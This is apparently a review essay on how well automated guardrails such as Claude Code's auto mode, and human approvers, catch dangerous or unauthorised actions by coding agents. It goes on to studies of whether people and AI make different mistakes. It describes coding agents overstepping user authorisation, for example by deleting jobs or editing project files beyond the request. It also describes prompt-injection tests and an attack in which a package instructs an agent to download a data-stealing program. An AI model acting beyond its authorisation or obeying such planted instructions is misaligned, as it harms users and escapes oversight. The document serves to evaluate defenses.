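In August 2026 Anthropic reported a lower miss rate from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had not had access to. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

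Of the 17%, 12% and 7% miss rates, only the last two compare an earlier and a later version on the same kind of case, so the three together don't show steady progress. The 17% is for the 52 actions in March, which were accidents from employees' sessions that Anthropic knew of because someone had refused them or flagged them afterwards. The other two are for Apollo's attacks, which were built to find where the classifier fails. In the March table, the same system missed 17% of the accidents but 5.7% of the synthetic leaks, so the miss rate depends on the choice of cases. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate alongside the fall from 12% to 7%, so some of the gain could have come from stricter blocking.

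A low failure rate can also be due mostly to the model that the guardrail protects. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the guardrail had very few successful attacks left to prevent. The effect of an automated reviewer is clearer in OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, where review mode cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

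### The case for automated checks

Programs have their clearest advantage over people in tasks that require sustained attention. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the rate at which testers blocked dangerous commands fell as the session went on, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Automated checks are also fast, and many can run at once. The approval system that Wu and colleagues built took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, often runs three or four Claude Code sessions in parallel, and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Vorwerck.

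These accounts come from the vendor and its customers, and fewer interruptions do not by themselves improve safety. Vorwerck also reports that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but the figure does not show how many of the blocks were correct.

The most important advantage of guardrails in the long run may be that their performance can be measured. A developer can run a guardrail on the same thousands of actions before and after a change, and an outside firm can hold back a set of cases to test whether an improvement generalises. That is hard to do with a human reviewer, who may remember the cases. Once a correction works, the developer can give it to every user.

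However, *ABSENTIA* points out that measuring false alarms requires cases known to be safe, which real applications don't supply. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of case may also be a poor guide to the rate on another.

### The test on 128 ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files, cancelling jobs or restarting services. Many were vague, but each came with an exact list of what the user had authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds jobs with very similar names.

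The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81%.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the exemption for file edits. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. Auto mode doesn't review such edits, so it allowed all 51 of the unsafe ones. In the test, these project files represented the state of the live system, so the exemption would do less damage in a project that stores its live records elsewhere.

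But the exemption explains only part of the result. Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues had deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and telling them apart often required knowing what a job was for or who owned it. The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, so it often couldn't check these details. Anthropic's 52 cases, by contrast, came from ordinary work, and somebody had noticed each of them, so they probably overrepresent conspicuous dangers.

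Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, so a test with fewer such requests would have given a lower overall miss rate. An AI judge labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with its labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

Ji and colleagues are right that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Their 81% is the miss rate on requests designed to be hard to interpret, as of April 2026, before the changes that Anthropic described in August. But the result does show that a user who often gives vague instructions should not count on a miss rate near 17%. Anthropic's March launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when it lacked context or the user's intent was ambiguous.

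The guardrail still did some good. The agent safely completed 29.7% of requests without auto mode and 32.8% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from restarting services, where the share rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

### Dangers that don't appear in the text

A guardrail can also fail because its input shows no sign of the danger. Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A check that reads only the request and the command cannot distinguish the two versions.

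Giving an AI approver more of the conversation reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, but it also raised the share of matching safe tasks that the approver blocked from 52.0% to 61.8%. The extra text made the approver more likely to block tasks in general, but not much better at distinguishing dangerous tasks from safe ones.

Wu and colleagues then built a system called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, records what it changed, and shows the record to the approver before the change becomes permanent. If the approver objects, Caper restores the earlier state. They also replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, keeping the same agent and approving model, neither of which was Anthropic's. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the share of safe twins blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

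They built these tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses, so the large gain is not surprising. On a broader benchmark, the same replacement cut harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, and nobody tested it against an attacker trying to evade it. Still, the results suggest that giving a guardrail better information can help more than making it stricter.

### Shared blind spots and unfinished work

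A language model that checks another language model may make the same mistakes. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic said the classifier ran on the same model. A model that interprets a vague request too generously when it acts might do the same when it judges. Most of the misses Anthropic examined fit this explanation, because the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier doesn't help if both misread the user's words. But the test didn't compare different models as judges, so it can't show how much the shared model contributed to the errors.

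Blocking an action also leaves the task unfinished, and whether it then gets done safely depends on the agent. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a command for updating a database would also have deleted three tables. Caper blocked it and gave the reason. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update. With Caper, the agent safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 17.6% when no check intervened. Inside Claude Code, it safely completed only 40.2% with Caper, even though harm was just as rare.

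## Human approval and an automated check tested on the same dangerous commands

One argument for guardrails is that people are poor at routine approval. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested people and auto mode on the same dangerous commands.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. In an environment set up for the study, a coding agent asked each tester to approve one command after another. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

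The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
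| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both checks and let either one stop a command, the two checks would have stopped 943. Adding the person to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

One reason for the tiny gain is that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%. The testers' low catch rate was a much bigger reason. A reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would have brought the combined rate to 94.5%.

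The size of the overlap may not be the same for other commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a dozen, most of the 116 misses could come from one or two that looked harmless to almost everyone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If the command appeared after a set time rather than at a randomly chosen prompt, the later group would include more people who click through prompts quickly. Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low overall block rate, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start.

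### Routine approval and careful review

Anthropic sells auto mode, the guardrail that did better in this test, and the commands favored it because their danger was clear from the text. Auto mode did much worse on the ambiguous requests of Ji and colleagues and on the harmless-looking commands that Wu and colleagues used to test Caper.

On his blog a day after Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't lead to safe behaviour. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode, and he described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a third-party package contains instructions for the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. A person who reads only the prompt would probably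 miss this too, though someone who knows the project might wonder why its tests suddenly need a download.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had no work to lose and didn't know which folder held the only copy of something important. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that permission decisions depend on the scope and risk of an action, whether it fits the task, how familiar the person is with the agent, and where the agent is running. The test setting probably lowered the testers' catch rate, though it's hard to say by how much.

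Anthropic's article also doesn't mention training the participants in how coding agents fail or what to look for in a command. It calls them professional testers, and its chart caption calls them developers, so many may have understood the commands well. But that is expertise in the subject rather than in checking AI.

The largest gap in the experiment is that Anthropic doesn't report false-alarm rates, meaning how often the testers and the classifier rejected harmless prompts. A tester who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would on average catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, so the result doesn't show that the testers could tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Anthropic did measure a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the classifier on its employees' actions in March. Auto mode therefore probably didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything, but the 0.4% comes from other actions and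 an earlier version.

The August experiment is still good evidence for a narrower claim, that an untrained person clicking through prompts is a weak check and auto mode is a much stronger one when the command itself reveals the danger. The gap of 75 percentage points is too wide for chance, and only a very different set of commands could close it. But in March Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people approve prompts when nobody has given them a reason to be careful.

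### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. We can't learn much from this rate alone about how carefully they review commands, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic compares it with how users respond when Claude presents a plan before starting work, which they reject 39% of the time.

So users of the same product respond quite differently depending on what they are asked. However, the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous commands. A user may reject a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach, and users surely want to change plans more often than they ought to block commands.

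*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split within individuals. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but they suggest that neither careful code review nor awareness of the risk necessarily makes developers careful with permission prompts.

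Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line Claude Code users had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For these users, the alternative to auto mode is no review at all, so the comparison with human approval hardly matters.

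### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only those from account holders who had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

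Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that auto mode cut serious accidents by more than half.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so a lower one doesn't necessarily mean less harm. In a hypothetical example, users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious unintended harm. The pipeline flags all the harmful sessions and many harmless ones, for a total of 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. The harm rates are then exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, although auto mode prevented nothing. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions ran in each mode or how many the pipeline flagged, so readers can't tell whether something like this happened.

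Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves. If they followed that advice, the work most likely to damage a production database took place in manual sessions. Auto mode also lets the agent run for longer, which could bias the comparison the other way by giving each session more chances to go wrong. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, but any of these selection effects could also produce that pattern. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it adds little evidence beyond the experiment with testers.

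### Comparisons by others

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that had no vendor funding. Its participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven belonged to the assigned task, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

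A group of 34 people decided on every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model reviewed the actions first, and people decided only on those it flagged. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions and three of the eleven required ones. By Yan's figures, it would have blocked all ten if its flags had been final.

| | Overreaching actions blocked | Required actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| People decide on every action | 59.6% | 5.9% |
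| Model blocks whatever it flags | 100% (7 of 7) | 27% (3 of 11) |
| People decide on what the model flags | 53.9% | 3.1% |

When people had the final say, they let through nearly half of the actions the model had caught. The prompts described each action in the same plain language for both groups, so people could see what the assistant was trying to do but not why the model had flagged it. In Anthropic's experiment, the same arrangement would have stopped only the 137 commands that both the testers and the automated check blocked, or 13.0%, unless seeing the flag had made the testers more careful.

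Yan's participants still caught far more than Anthropic's testers, but they had only 18 decisions to make, in everyday language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The actions also differed in kind. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome. Only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Approving the phone call counts as a miss, but it is much less harmful than approving the deletion of a database.

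A third group, of 35 people, wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. This simple filter did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreaching actions. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when the assistant asked.

The model's perfect catch rate is less of an advantage when overreach is rare. If 1 action in 100 were out of bounds, out of 1,000 actions the model would stop all 10 bad ones and about 270 good ones, while people would stop about 6 bad ones and 58 good ones. The model would be the better choice only if a miss did more than about 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. Eleven required actions are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably, so the exact number means little, but counting false alarms can reverse the ranking of person and guardrail.

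People have done much better in content moderation, where checking is the reviewer's whole job. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 social media videos, 823 of which contained material that some advertisers avoid. The reviewers caught 97% of these risky videos. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98%, but only 84% of the videos it flagged were risky, compared with 98% for the reviewers. That means Gemini wrongly flagged about 23% of the other videos, and the reviewers about 2%. The reviewers cost $974 and Gemini cost $56.

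These models are several generations old, so the gap in false alarms is weak evidence about current ones. The human score is also generous, because the reviewers produced the original labels and a senior colleague checked a sample of them. It therefore partly measures agreement within one team at Zefr, the advertising technology company where Levi and colleagues work. Agreement between moderators can be much lower. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), human moderators judging whether posts on the social network Bluesky were rude agreed with one another on 83–92% of posts, and AI models agreed with Bluesky's own moderation service on 84–91%. When people disagree this much, a difference of a few points between a person and a model may reflect whose labels count as correct.

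Even if the scoring was generous, a catch rate near 97% is a useful counterexample to the 13.6%. The reviewers knew what they were looking for, and more than half of the videos contained it. Anthropic's testers were working on another task when one bad command appeared among dozens of ordinary ones. Both results would make sense if people check well when checking is their task and poorly when it interrupts their task, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove that.

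### An experiment that would compare them fairly

A fair test would have developers work for several days on copies of projects they already know, so that they have the background knowledge that makes human review worthwhile but can't damage the originals. Researchers would train a random half of them in how coding agents fail and how to check the agents' actions. Within each half, some developers would decide whether to approve each action, and others would see only plans, high-stakes actions and anything a guardrail had held back. The guardrail would also run alone on the same actions.

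Each dangerous action would need a similar but safe counterpart, as in the Caper experiments, so that false alarms are measured on matched cases. Some dangers should be plain from the command, some recognisable only to a person who knows the project, and some hidden in a script the reviewer would have to open. An outside group should write the cases and keep them secret from the guardrail's vendor. The main results would be how much harm got through and how much work got finished, because blocking a command does little good if the agent then does the same damage another way.

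The hardest choice is how many dangerous actions to plant. Participants start to look out for them if each person gets several, but giving each person only one requires a large experiment. Under the usual statistical standards, each group needs about 250 dangerous actions to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 89%. At one action per person, four groups of developers would require about 1,000 people, roughly as many as Anthropic hired, but each would be needed for days instead of a single session.

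## Do people and AI make different mistakes, and can a team use them?

In Anthropic's experiment, adding a person to auto mode barely raised the catch rate, partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Even when team members make different mistakes, they need a way to pick the right answer when they disagree. Most experiments measure only the end result, so they can't show whether a team failed because its members made the same mistakes or because they couldn't tell who was right.

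### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average), with a correction for small samples. If people alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means teams average 75.

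On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Teams beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers tested several tasks using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73% accuracy. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was below the AI's 73%.

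Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so someone who couldn't recognise a fake review also had to judge whether the AI was right about it. If they are right, synergy should become rarer as AI overtakes people on more tasks.

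Most of those systems predated generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026) covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI and shows the same pattern. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

The second figure is much less certain than the first, because it comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the figure shrank to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because it measures them against whichever scored higher in each experiment, the person or the AI, and when those two scores are close, the higher one is partly luck.

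Teams did better against both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the idea that people add most when they aren't redoing the AI's work, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the 2024 review, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 data but made no significant difference in the 2024 data.

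Results also varied widely between experiments. By the usual measure, about 93% of the variation in both 2026 comparisons reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. Many teams could therefore have beaten both of their members despite the average of −0.35, and that average is little help in predicting how a particular hospital's team would do.

AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, in what they call a sanity check. They also had an agent built on a different company's model repeat some of the decisions. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. But they acknowledge that models from different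 companies may make similar errors, which is also a concern with guardrails built on language models.

### Opportunity and risk on 3,957 questions

In an October 2026 study, Shi and colleagues directly measured how much the errors of people and AI overlap. They used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them related to overseeing AI. Some questions asked whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. Others asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred.

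The researchers recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of AI assistance and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgements. The most common answer among the three counted as the human answer. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same questions, though neither was among the strongest models by the time the study appeared.

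Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of all questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and the risk as the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. For Sonnet and people without help, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these and the overall accuracies.

| Share of all questions | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
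|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever either side has one, would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. A real selector starts with the AI's answers and sometimes switches to the human's. Switching raises its score only if it switches more often on opportunity questions than on risk questions, which restates the break-even rule.

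People's and Sonnet's mistakes differ less than the 12.7% suggests. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 13% of the questions (37.5% of 34.7%), and the opportunity would be nearly 22% instead of 12.7%. They were both wrong on 22% of the questions, so questions that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other.

Still, people's errors overlapped less with an AI's than the two AIs' errors did with each other. The correlation, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were less accurate overall than either model. In these data, then, how much a second checker helped an AI depended on more than the checker's own accuracy.

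### How much of the opportunity is real?

Some of the opportunity is luck. About half of the questions had only two possible answers, and on those someone flipping a coin would be right half the time when the AI was wrong. If all the questions had two answers, coin-flipping would have produced an "opportunity" of about 17%, more than the actual raters did, and no selector could have used any of it. Guessing also lowers the correlation between people's errors and an AI's. The study doesn't separate lucky answers from informed ones, so probably no method could reach the 78.0% ceiling.

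Some patterns are too lopsided to be luck, though. In one set of questions, an AI trading agent received insider tips and then reported to its manager. Sonnet called 31 reports deceptive that people correctly judged honest, while the reverse happened only twice. On robot tasks with specific instructions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused 2 that people accepted.

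But people were also stricter than Sonnet about the robot in general. Sonnet accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, while people accepted only one that Sonnet refused. People therefore helped partly by being readier to refuse, and a developer might get some of the same benefit by making the AI stricter.

The 12.7% also depends on the choice of questions, so it is no guide to how often people could correct an AI in ordinary work. The researchers wanted tasks that leave room for improvement, so they kept only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%. They rejected one on finding hidden backdoors in computer code because the AI already scored 95.8%, which left at most 4.2% of the answers for people to correct.

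An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found less room for people to correct the AI. It compared people with GPT-5-mini on a broader mix of tasks, where the AI scored 68.9% and people 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The raters in both studies were members of the public, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes, especially on the graduate-level science questions in the earlier study.

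### Help from AI made people's errors more like the AI's

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet offered three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, and nothing showed which one Sonnet favoured. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

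| Human accuracy | Three candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the same model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the same model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the opportunity fell from 12.7% of all questions to about 7%, so even a perfect selector would have reached only about 72% accuracy.

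Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about replies. Sonnet's reasons may have persuaded them even though its ranking was hidden.

The second method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing a finished answer.

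Assistance could also mislead people when the AI had reached the right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its smaller questions and partial answers. Each of the three raters started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each chose a different wrong director.

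Poor advice caused some of the damage. On the factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 points when they saw Sonnet's candidates. The assistants couldn't search the web, although the models could when they answered the factual and cultural questions on their own. An assistant with web search might have done less harm.

The comparison is also observational. The researchers collected the three conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that participants were assigned at random. Eleven people made all the unaided judgements about the robot, so the habits of a few individuals could have affected the result. However, the assisted raters did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as they would if they were following the model. Less capable raters would probably have done worse on both kinds of question.

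Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The second increase could be chance, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the help changed how often people corrected the AI's mistakes.

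### Why selecting between the two answers rarely helped

Another approach keeps people and the AI apart and lets a program choose between their answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, varying the dataset, the model, the kind of assistance, the measure of confidence and how it was rescaled. For each one they counted only the decision rule that did best on the test questions, which overstates how well the method works. Even so, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI, whichever was better.

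The results were a little better when the researchers applied one simple rule to all the test questions. The rule compared how often the three people agreed with one another and how often the AI repeated its answer over five attempts, then used the answer from the more consistent side. It raised accuracy from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. A rule that always picked the better of the two answers would have reached 79.1%.

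People could have corrected Gemini on 418 questions in the test set. The simple rule made 86 of these corrections. But accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, or about 27 questions, so the rule must also have replaced about 60 of Gemini's right answers with wrong ones.

Weak confidence signals are one reason. Between a question Sonnet got right and one it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters. On the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their best selection rule improved on the AI by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a study of that size.

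An AI can also be wrong consistently. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that people got right. The simple rule kept Sonnet's answer on all 39. Any system that sends people only the cases where the AI's answers vary will miss such errors, which may be among those that most need a person.

People don't necessarily know better when the AI is uncertain. In disagreements where Sonnet's five answers were split and only one side was right, people were right in 33 of 50 cases on cultural questions but only 11 of 28 on reasoning puzzles. A selector needs to predict whether people will be right as well as whether the AI will be wrong, and most of the confidence measures predict only whether the AI will be wrong.

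With signals this poor, ignoring people can be the safest policy. One rule the researchers fitted to Gemini's training questions chose Gemini every time, so it did no harm but missed all 418 corrections.

Shi and colleagues also had a language model decide from the question alone who should answer. It followed written guidance based on the human strengths that Xu and colleagues had observed, such as recognising social manipulation. On average, this method did no better than people alone or the AI alone. The patterns from the earlier tasks apparently didn't carry over to the new ones. The same could happen with the lopsided patterns in insider-trading reports and robot tasks, which the researchers found only by examining the results afterwards.

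### Where combinations did win

Selecting between human and AI judgements has worked in fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and people working without help judged 80.6% correctly by majority vote. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed.

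The researchers let people decide the 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, on which this confidence was 62% or lower. People were right on 71.3% of them and the AI on 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which removed more than a quarter of the AI's errors.

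These gains are probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on. Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may also reflect practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised raters, the combination, at 90.3%, still beat the AI, but the search results and quotations no longer helped.

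The fact-checking system succeeded because people were better than the AI on the cases it handed to them. But in Xu and colleagues' study, unaided people scored 28.4% on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, while the AI scored 37.7%, so handing all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. Anyone planning to send an AI's uncertain cases to people can check for this in advance by testing the intended reviewers and the AI on a sample of such cases with known answers.

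Pooling answers means no one has to decide whom to trust on each case. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because their different errors tended to cancel out. The best results came from several people and several models together, which is very different from one doctor checking one AI. Few clinics could afford such a group for routine notes.

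In both successes, people contributed judgements that the AI's verdict hadn't influenced. But independence can't be enough on its own, because the unaided raters in the study by Shi and colleagues were just as independent, and the selection rules still gained almost nothing from them. People and AI do make different mistakes, but outside a few tasks, the methods tested so far seldom identify which of them is wrong.

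## What training users changes

Choosing between a person's answer and an AI's rarely helped, because nothing reliably indicated which one was wrong. Training might teach people to recognise the wrong answer. But user training can mean a lecture on how language models work, a lesson in writing prompts or an afternoon of hunting for planted errors, and a result for one kind is weak evidence about the others. The table shows five kinds of training as a clinic might offer them to a doctor who uses an AI scribe.

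| What the training teaches | What the doctor would learn | How it could reduce errors |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works | Language models can write fluent sentences that nothing in the consultation supports | The doctor stops treating fluency as a sign of accuracy |
| How to prompt | How to ask for a note that quotes the transcript behind each claim | The drafts contain fewer errors, or errors that are easier to check |
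| Where this system fails | This scribe sometimes records physical examinations during telephone calls | The doctor looks hardest where the risk is greatest |
| What its failures feel like | The doctor edits practice notes with planted errors and finds out which ones got through | Having missed some, the doctor checks more |
| A working routine | The doctor reads the examination section first and compares it with memory | The check happens even on a busy day |

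One course can combine several of these, and they can work against each other. A doctor who learns to get better drafts from the scribe may also see less need to check them.

### General courses on AI

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants acted as a language model going through training. Afterwards they rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. But people tend to feel they understand a subject better just after a lesson, and a self-rating doesn't show whether they would catch more errors.

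What people know about AI, as measured by a test, may be more useful than what they think they know. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about health chatbots made people with higher objective AI literacy more confident in their decisions, while people with lower literacy mostly lost trust. But people can be more confident about when to rely on an AI and still be wrong. The trials with physicians are more relevant because they scored the work itself.

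### Physicians with and without a language model

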